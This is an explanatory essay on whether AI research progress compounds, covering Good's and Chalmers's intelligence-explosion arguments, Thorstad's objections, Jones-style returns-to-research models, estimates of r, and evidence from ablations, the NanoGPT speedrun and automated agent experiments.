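# Does AI progress accumulate? How far AI research builds on itself, and what that means for an intelligence explosion

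## What it means for AI progress to accumulate

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) able to improve AI will set off accelerating growth in machine intelligence, leading to a break in human history. Its central mechanism is the intelligence explosion, in which AI's contribution to AI research causes a self-sustaining acceleration in capability. AI systems help build successors that are better at building successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The hypothesis assumes that progress accumulates. "Accumulates" covers several separate claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

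### Good's argument and Chalmers's induction

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his guess about its form still looks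 plausible. He expected a very large artificial neural network, fluent in language, that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement.

The argument covers only one step. It gives a reason to expect a second machine better than the first, but it doesn't establish how much better the second would be or how much work it would need to do to produce a third. Good did guess that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human ability could reach ultraintelligence at about double the cost, but that estimate is also for the first step only. He asserts, without further argument, that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

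The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill in the later steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses AI for a system of at least human level, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban intervenes. The explosion happens in the move from AI+ to AI++, which Chalmers supports with an argument by mathematical induction. Call the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If every AIₙ builds an AIₙ₊₁ that is at least δ times as intelligent, the sequence eventually passes any level of intelligence, including AI++.

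Chalmers's argument is an induction, so it needs a starting case and a rule that leads from each case to the next, and the rule is harder to establish. Besides being more intelligent than AI₁, AI₂ must be able to design a system that AI₁ could not, one that exceeds AI₂ by the same factor by which AI₂ exceeds AI₁. Chalmers therefore assumes a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

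The thesis has to hold at every step, because each gain is the input to the next and a shortfall at one step shrinks every later gain. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if a 10% gain yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, as in Chalmers's own example of failure, intelligence never rises much more than 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow.

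Diminishing returns do not always produce a ceiling. In reply to a sceptic, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy notes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit although every term is smaller than the one before. Gains per generation that shrank in the same pattern (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%) would also compound without limit. But a hundredfold rise would then take roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, so the lack of a ceiling gives little reason to expect an explosion.

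Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems, over perhaps a hundred steps. Even that is a strong claim. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders have not given good reason to expect it, since ideas for improvement tend to get harder to find.

### How developers build and improve language models

The systems at issue today are mostly large language models, neural networks that generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, a training procedure adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) on an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code until the network predicts well how a text continues. Post-training then turns this general predictor into a useful system. Developers may train it further on examples of good answers, or use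 reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method suits mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks that come with tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

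Both stages consume compute, the amount of calculation that developers use to train AI, run it or test research ideas. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives rough yearly rates for three trends that let developers do more. Better chips provide about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year. Spending on chips has grown about 2.5 times a year. Algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year, which means a model needs about a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. Multiplied together, these rates give a little over elevenfold growth a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold because every factor is uncertain.

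Researchers measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores are easy to compare across models, but they have no natural unit, so nobody knows whether going from 40% to 50% is as large an advance as going from 80% to 90%.

### Four links

"AI progress accumulates" can mean any of four things, and an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described draws on all of them:

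- Findings add up. Researchers can use several discoveries together and get roughly the product of their separate gains, an effect known as stacking.
- Successors inherit gains. Whatever made one system better is still available when developers build the next.
- Gains transfer between abilities. Progress in one domain raises performance in others.
- Gains raise research output faster than problems harden. Better AI speeds up research by more than enough to make up for the growing difficulty of what is left to discover.

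Three imagined gains show how differently these can turn out.

Suppose two teams each find a training algorithm that reaches the same performance with a third less compute. If the algorithms remove unrelated inefficiencies, a model that uses both needs four ninths of the original compute. If they remove the same inefficiency, the model still needs two thirds, and the later finding adds nothing. Later models should be easy to train with either algorithm from the start, because an algorithm is code, as long as the saving holds at a larger scale. The gains should also transfer to most abilities if the algorithm improves prediction across all kinds of text. It is less clear that the saving will increase research output. A team can use the compute it saves to run more experiments, but if the next algorithm takes twice as many experiments to find, the extra compute may not be enough.

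Better mathematics training data have a different limitation. Suppose a company pays mathematicians to write ten thousand hard problems with answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning on them raises its model's score on a mathematics benchmark. The company can reuse the problems for a successor, but it must pay for the training again, and a much stronger model may have little left to learn from them. Transfer to other skills matters most. If practice in mathematics also makes the model better at finding errors in code or planning experiments, the problems help with further AI research. If it only improves the model's mathematics, the company has to buy new problems to improve its chemistry. Some researchers think AI abilities mostly expand this way, one domain at a time.

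Chalmers saw the difficulty and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". He supposes a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, where better programmers build still better ones. An explosion in G then leads to an explosion in another capacity H, such as a particular kind of reasoning, only if H rises with G. He treats how far abilities rise together as an open question, but he expects enough of them to do so for an explosion to be interesting.

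A coding assistant affects the next model only through the work researchers do with it. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a researcher's time and the assistant halves it. Five days of work now fit into four. The code and experimental results that researchers produce with its help carry over to later models, but the assistant itself does not become part of them. A second assistant that speeds up the same typing would save much less time than the first, so the gains stack only weakly. The assistant does affect research output directly, though how far that effect goes is uncertain. Toby Walsh, the sceptic Yampolskiy was replying to, objected that the singularity argument confuses being good at a task with being able to get better at it. An assistant can write excellent code and still be no help in deciding which experiment is worth running. Yampolskiy, who leans towards expecting a singularity,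 thought this was probably the strongest of Walsh's six objections.

### Accumulating and accelerating

Even if findings add up and successors inherit everything, progress need not speed up. For example, the capability of the best AI system, on some scale, might be 1 this year and then 2, 3 and 4 in the following years. Each system starts where the last one ended and nothing is lost, but capability still grows by only one unit a year. Progress could accumulate at this constant speed for a century without an intelligence explosion.

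A series of 1, 2, 4, 8 looks more like an intelligence explosion than 1, 2, 3, 4 does, but whether it accelerates depends on how one measures growth. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the number of units added, from relative growth, the percentage added. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 accelerates in absolute terms but grows at a steady 100% a year in relative terms, while the relative growth of 1, 2, 3, 4 slows from 100% to 50% to 33%. Steady doubling may also be too slow to count as an explosion. At one doubling every two years, a thousandfold rise takes about twenty years. For this reason, most writers on the intelligence explosion have in mind growth whose percentage rate keeps rising.

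Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. The steps in the series 1, 2, 4, 8 keep growing, but on a base-2 logarithmic scale the series becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, and the steps are equal. Chalmers concedes that rescaling can make his argument fail, and asks only that the measure agree reasonably well with intuitive judgments of intelligence. This dependence on scale is a real weakness when progress is measured with benchmarks, because their units are arbitrary.

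In *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026), Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes looking at how much work a system must do to reach a given result, rather than how capable it is. Sunehag counts this work in computing steps, for example, and uses the count to define two kinds of progress that people easily confuse.

Cumulative deepening means reaching further by reusing earlier products. The achievements in a series get harder to reach from the original starting point, but the products of earlier stages reduce the work each new one takes. In Sunehag's example, a string of zeros and ones grows by one digit at each stage, and the task is to report whether the number of ones is odd or even. A system that starts afresh each time has to read the whole string, which takes n + 1 steps at stage n. A system that has kept its previous answer and its place in the string needs 2 steps,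 however long the string is. Over a hundred stages, starting afresh takes 5,150 steps and reusing the previous answer takes 200. The saving keeps growing, but the system that reuses its answers does as much work at stage 100 as at stage 2, so it is accumulating, like the series 1, 2, 3, 4, without getting better at taking the next step.

Recursive gain is stricter. It requires a system to help produce a successor that makes improvements more efficiently than the system itself does. The successor must either need less work for a comparable next step or make a bigger step with the same resources. Sunehag reserves the term recursive improvement for gains of this kind that continue along a chain of successors. The successor has to be compared with the system that produced it, because a fixed level of performance can get easier to reach even if the next step up does not get easier. If an improvement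 takes 1,000 steps of work, successors can reduce that number at most 999 times, because every successful attempt takes at least one step. A long chain must therefore eventually move on to larger improvements.

Chalmers's induction does not require recursive gain. Suppose every generation makes its successor 10% more capable with the same amount of work. Capability then compounds as he describes, but the sequence involves no recursive gain if 10% improvements count as comparable across generations.

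### Faster progress without recursive gain

AI improvements can arrive faster and faster even when each takes more work than the one before. Suppose three successive improvements require 100, 150 and 225 units of work. A laboratory that does 10 units a month needs ten months for the first. If it doubles its capacity before each of the next two, the second takes seven and a half months and the third a little over five and a half.

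The simplest source of added capacity is money, as in the growth in chip spending that Genewein and colleagues report. Yampolskiy does not count purchases of existing hardware as recursive improvement; he argues that a system would have to design a faster kind of memory, not just buy more of the old kind. Sunehag points to another source, the growing number of contributors and the work they share. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, reported 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and developers train new models partly on selected public code. Outside firms also prepare training material in parallel. Scale AI, one such supplier, said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved environments for reinforcement learning.

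Shifting work from people to machines has a similar effect. Suppose a project needs twelve weeks of researchers' time and four weeks of computing, and the two can run side by side, so the project takes twelve weeks. Then AI agents take over most of the programming, and the researchers need only five weeks while the computers need seven. The project now finishes in seven weeks, although the amount of computing has nearly doubled. The same improvement takes fewer researcher hours but more machine operations, so Sunehag counts the two separately. A claim that AI has made AI research more efficient means little unless it is clear which count it refers to.

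Extra money and recruits eventually run out, so acceleration that depends on them should fade. Work done by AI may be an exception, because better models can supply more of it. Sunehag describes such a loop, in which models help produce code and training tasks used to build stronger models. Capability could then keep accelerating even if each comparable improvement took at least as much effort to find as the last, as long as AI added research effort faster than the remaining problems got harder.

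## How research returns decide whether progress speeds up

Economists have an equation for the race between research effort and the growing difficulty of what is left to discover. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to model the growth of whole economies, and several recent models of AI-driven research start from it:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the amount they get done changes when more people work at once. Twice as many researchers get twice as much done if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as much if λ is 0.5, because some duplicate one another's work or spend their time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

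The exponent β (beta) stands for the fishing-out effect: researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(−β)

The left side is now the percentage growth rate. Each time technology doubles, the growth rate produced by the same researchers falls by a factor of 2^β. This means the rate halves with each doubling if β is 1, and earlier discoveries don't affect it if β is 0.

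If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers cannot keep technology growing exponentially. In the long run, A grows in proportion to t^(1/β), so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. With a β of 0.5, for example, A grows with the square of time. Jones explained the steady growth of modern economies by arguing that the number of researchers had grown exponentially, which made up for the rising difficulty of research.

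For growth to stay steady in this way, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort must equal λ/β. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is 2, technology doubles twice each time cumulative research effort doubles.

### When AI supplies the researchers

In Jones's economy, better technology does not directly add researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord shows what changes when it does in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) (Forethought is a research organisation). Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency, the amount of AI work that a unit of compute yields, and let C be the compute available for research. The research labour is then L = C·A, and the equation becomes:

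dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

A software intelligence explosion happens without any additional chips, so C is fixed. Dividing by A again then gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. But the next doubling is 2^β times as hard, so it takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

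Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The AIs need 2 papers, then 6, then 18, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Problems get harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

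That example assumes λ is 1. The table below varies both exponents and assumes the first doubling takes eight months. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
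| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.15 | 161 months | never finish |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 80 months | never finish |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.93 | 60 months | about 120 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 26 months | about 27 months |

The last column is the sum of a series. When each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, the total is 8 × (1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + …) months, or about 120, even though the series never ends. Taken literally, the model implies that efficiency becomes infinite ten years after the start. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He treats the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then.

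With an r of 1.25, the first ten doublings take 60 months, compared with 80 months under steady doubling. Someone living through the first few years of this acceleration could easily mistake it for a steady trend. So an r just above 1 meets the condition for an explosion, but progress won't look explosive for a long time.

The pace also doesn't depend on r alone. Raising λ to 1 and β to 0.8 leaves r at 1.25, but each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the whole series finishes in about 62 months instead of 120.

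Papers on this subject define r in different ways. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both that definition and the one used here put the threshold at 1, so a mix-up is easy to miss, but the bottom row of the table has an r of 2 as defined here and 1.5 as Ord defines it.

In this model, the number of AI researchers that the chips can run grows, but each stays as capable as before. Ord points out that this makes it more a model of a labour explosion than of an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making their successors smarter whenever that would be more productive.

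### Estimating r from past research

The simplest estimate of r divides a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues examined how much research it takes to keep various technologies improving. One of their cases is the productivity of the whole US economy, meaning its output from a given amount of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which puts r at about 0.27. Their slightly different method gives a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, and so an r of 0.32. If AI research had returns like that, an intelligence explosion based on software alone would stall almost at once, because each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the last.

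These figures are less certain than they look. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the Jones equation to the same data and got a similar r of about 0.25. But research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, that their effects are very hard to tell apart. For estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations. They could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

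A poor measure of research effort is a more likely explanation than research having no effect on productivity, which would be odd. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by an estimate of researchers' wages, which they based on the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. The estimate of r is reliable only if you already believe that this quantity drives productivity.

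For AI, evidence from software is more relevant. Erdil and colleagues, from the research group Epoch AI, studied Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have updated often since 2013. They converted its gains in playing strength into efficiency gains by estimating how much extra computing would have produced the same improvement. A rise of about 99 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating for chess players, counts as one doubling of efficiency. Their central estimate of r for computer chess is 0.8, which would mean that progress slows.

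Their estimates for other kinds of software are higher. Eth and Davidson list them as 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under simple numerical constraints), 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems (a kind of logical puzzle). Chess is the only one of these fields with a central estimate below 1, but it also has the most detailed data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent measurements of software progress are rare.

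The choice of what to count as research effort can move r across the threshold. Erdil and colleagues point out that for chess, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts with few people. If efficiency grows by 30% a year, the narrow group by 40% and the broad group by 15%, r is 0.75 using the narrow group and 2 using the broad one. Measuring efficiency poses a similar problem, because a new method may save far more compute on large problems than on small ones, and no single number captures that.

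Eth and Davidson made two upward adjustments to apply the estimates from these fields to modern AI. The estimates mostly concern training efficiency, so they leave out gains from post-training and from software that helps a model use tools. They also count only getting old abilities at lower cost, and leave out new abilities. Eth and Davidson think correcting either omission might double r, which brought their best guess to roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments, which may account for some of their discoveries. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) later reported an estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

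These adjustments are judgment calls, and each is bigger than the gap between the image-recognition estimate and 1. The downward one could be much too small. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses figures based on AI laboratories, with growth rates of about 1.3 for research compute, 0.85 for research labour and 1.1 for software. It gives compute about two thirds of the weight in producing research, so combined effort grew at a rate of about 1.15, which puts r just below 1. But if compute stops growing, only labour, which has the remaining third of the weight, can respond to better AI. The effective returns then drop about threefold, to roughly 0.3, and progress slows sharply. The weight given to compute is disputed, but the calculation shows that an r estimated while compute was growing cannot be assumed to hold once it stops.

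### Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find

Thorstad, whose case against Chalmers rests partly on diminishing returns, gives several examples. Drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and for less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014 (Moore's law), but Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in chipmaking fell eighteenfold over that period. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. Even a slow decline in productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

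All of this is compatible with the Jones model with β above zero, and an explosion needs β to be below λ. The rising difficulty compounds, as Thorstad says, but the supply of AI researchers does too, so compounding alone does not favour either side.

His chip example gives a very high r. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings. If research productivity fell eighteenfold while the pace held, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson cite estimates by Davidson of 5 to 7 for computing hardware, though they think these may be somewhat too high. So although chip research has become dramatically harder, each doubling of effort has still produced several doublings of the result. The objection would succeed if AI software behaved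 like the US economy as a whole, but most estimates of r for software fall between those for the economy and for chips, some below 1 and some above.

Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini also answered the sceptics in *Rebooting the singularity*. The paper includes a mathematical model of when strong growth should occur and evidence from machine learning that it could, drawn largely from the same set of estimates. When they shared a draft online, a reader noticed that it gave linear programming an r of 1.51, while the median estimate of Erdil and colleagues is about 1.08. Kirk-Giannini replied that the draft was meant to use the simple estimates, which divide one growth rate by another, because they depend less on the choice of model. That is a fair reason, but it shows that a defensible change of method can move r from barely above the threshold of 1 to well above it.

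The same reader questioned the assumption that doubling effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) doubles the number of AI researchers, because copies of one AI share the same training and blind spots, while a new hire brings different ideas. Kirk-Giannini asked the reader to imagine copying a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would start out identical, but they could retrain and develop their own ideas. A company that keeps hiring people, by contrast, has to settle for weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to suffer from groupthink.

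The dispute matters because a small shortfall in useful research labour can reverse the result. Suppose research labour grows as (C·A)^γ. If γ (gamma) is below 1, doubling effective compute less than doubles useful labour. Progress then accelerates only if γ times λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, progress speeds up if γ is 1 and slows down if γ is 0.75. Neither side had measurements of γ. Kirk-Giannini was confident that it is close to 1 for a digital researcher as flexible as a person, but this depends on AI researchers being that flexible.

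### Computing power and intelligence

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved at best linearly. Similarly, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

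Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially depends on the measure. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds of winning, and as Ord says, it is unclear which description is better. Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity hypothesis to produce a measure that has grown exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess are one, though it is less clear that they have much to do with intelligence.

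Models based on efficiency avoid the problem because they only need to count how many AI researchers the chips can run, but Thorstad's objection still limits what they can show. A million AIs as capable as a good engineer would do a great deal of research, but none of them would necessarily be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice, which is the gap Chalmers was arguing for. To reach that level, the extra research would also have to produce more capable AI.

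### Extraordinary claims and weaker ones

Thorstad's most general complaint is that the singularity hypothesis needs very strong evidence. It predicts a kind of growth that almost nothing sustains for long, so he thinks it should start with a low probability. His example of such growth is a model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

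Thorstad is right that the evidence falls short of supporting growth as explosive as Bostrom's. In the Jones model, if the first doubling takes 7.5 months and growth reaches infinity at 18 months, each doubling must take about 0.58 times as long as the last. Since λ is at most 1, that requires an r of at least 4.5, which is higher than every central estimate for software above. Slower acceleration is a much less extraordinary claim, because it requires only an r somewhat above 1, which several ordinary fields of software research may already have.

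In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond differently, separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the case for the weak version is considerably stronger and that this version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad is impatient with this kind of response. One topic of his interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, was why people keep "backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged".

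Both have a point. If the strong claim is false, Good's self-sustaining explosion does not happen, even if the weaker one is true. But the weaker claim can still matter a great deal. Eth and Davidson work out a case in which r is only 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Ord makes a similar point about a constant speed-up. If AI made research ten times as fast, every year would bring a decade of progress, and the shape of the curve would not change.

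### Whether high returns would last

An explosion also requires r to stay above 1 for long enough. Thorstad raises this point against Chalmers, who had supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggested that a fairly small difference in ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The comparison also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

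Human population shows that extrapolating a long-running trend can go badly wrong. According to Forethought's summary, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Forethought uses this as an example of a process with r above 1, in which more people had more ideas about farming, which fed still more people. Thorstad uses the same history as a warning, because a well-known 1960 model extended the curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026. It is now 2026 and the population is a little over eight billion. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

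Software must level off at some point too, because a given set of chips can do only so much, and r has to reach zero when the software is as good as it can be. Thorstad's objections about physical limits mainly concern heat, the size of atoms and the cost of chip factories, so they don't directly apply to an explosion that uses existing chips. Eth and Davidson accept that software has a ceiling, but argue that it is probably not close to the level of the first AI able to do all AI research. Humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings possible. Such an AI will also probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that there is a lot of waste to remove.

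The higher r starts, the longer progress accelerates. Suppose software can improve at most a millionfold, and r falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement, reaching zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.5, progress accelerates until efficiency has risen a hundredfold. If r starts at 1.1, progress accelerates only until efficiency has risen about 3.5-fold. Many of the estimates are close to 1.1 or 1.2, and starting there would give a short burst of acceleration rather than the many orders of magnitude that the singularity hypothesis requires.

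Nobody knows how r falls, and measuring today's returns can't reveal it. Ord shows that the difficulty is mathematical as well as practical, because whether growth runs away depends on how the speed of progress relates to A over A's whole future range, and a shortfall in one part of that range can be made up in another. An r above 1 over the past decade is some evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive without an assumption about how that relationship continues at higher levels of A. Ord suggests also tracking whether returns are rising or falling, and how far developers can shorten the generation time, which is the time one full round of AI improving AI takes.

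## Whether research findings add up

The Jones equation describes technology with a single number, A, which every discovery raises. For AI software, this assumes that researchers can use their discoveries together. Ten changes that each make training 5% more efficient will together make it 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times as efficient if each works as well with the others as it does alone. If the ten come in five pairs, and both changes in a pair remove the same waste, training becomes only 1.05⁵, or about 1.28, times as efficient. Two changes can also interfere with each other, so that a system with both does worse than it would with either alone.

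### Measuring how gains combine

The usual method is ablation. Researchers remove one component from a finished system, or swap it for an older version, and retrain the system. They then compare how much compute the original and altered systems need to reach the same performance. If the system needs 1.4 times as much compute without the component, the component has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.4. Multiplying the gains of all the components gives an estimate of their combined gain.

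Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether gains multiply this way in small transformers. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind most current language models. The team reverted four features of a modern transformer to roughly their 2017 versions, including how it represents word order and the step that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range. The efficiency gains measured by reverting one feature at a time multiply to 3.55, but the four newer versions together made training only 1.33 times as efficient. For all the tested changes since the LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

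The gains fall short of their product on both measures, but these experiments don't establish by how much. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted to results from models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55, although it also lowers the 7.9 to 5.9.

Removing parts one at a time, known as ablation, can understate or overstate their combined gain. If two changes remove the same waste, taking one out of the finished system makes no difference because the other still removes that waste, so ablation shows no gain from either. If two changes only work as a pair, taking out either one loses the whole saving, so ablation counts it twice. The results of Gundlach and colleagues look more like the second case, which they compare to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T.

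Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how gains from better model recipes and better training text combine. They trained small models using combinations of seven published recipes and seven public text collections, dating from 2019 to 2025. At their largest compute budget, better recipes improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold and better text improved it 12-fold, which would multiply to about 44-fold. The newest recipe and newest text together improved it by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is the saving a developer would actually get. Patel and Han still describe the two sources as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Both results can be right because benchmark scores and compute savings are different scales.

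### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids the multiplication problem. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and race to train a language model to predict text to a fixed standard. The model is the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Each record has to beat the one before, so contestants test every new change on top of the changes already in the code.

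METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR, 2026). Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The average gain was about 4.5% per record, very close to the textbook case of 5% gains, but the contest continued for 77 steps.

By METR's classification, most of the 31-fold speed-up came from shallow and moderate changes, which together gave a factor of about 21. Deep ideas and breakthroughs gave the remaining factor of about 1.5. One record came from switching to a newly released software library for attention, which gave a 30% speed-up. Techniques that contestants imported from papers and libraries gave a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted gave 3.0, and ideas they invented gave 1.6. So the gains from published findings can combine, at least when people pick out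 the findings that work.

The contest also produced more gains after progress seemed to have stopped. The record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025 and then fell by another 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes that each saved between half a second and four seconds. Its author, who was responsible for most of that drop, did not work in AI and had been looking at language models for about six months. By June 2026, an AI research project at Recursive had cut the record to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026).

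The record history includes only successes, as METR points out. Nobody knows how many ideas contestants tried and dropped because they didn't improve the existing code. The speedrun therefore shows that a long series of well-chosen changes can add up, but it is weak evidence of how often a new finding will.

### Karpathy's automated runs

Automated research makes the failures easier to count. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an AI agent experiment on nanochat, his code for training small language models. In each experiment, the agent changed the code and trained a model, and if the result improved, it started the next experiment from the changed code. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

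Karpathy found the 20 improvements on a 12-layer model, then applied them all to a 24-layer one. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Each change reduced the time by about 0.6% on average, and one change was kept for every 35 experiments. Several of the changes corrected oversights, such as a component that lacked a scaling factor and so spread the model's attention too widely. Schmid writes that all the changes carried over to the larger model, but warns that this was not a controlled study. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* gives a higher success rate for work on the same code, with 29 changes kept from 276 experiments.

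The company Prime Intellect ran a bigger test on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and related settings. The aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

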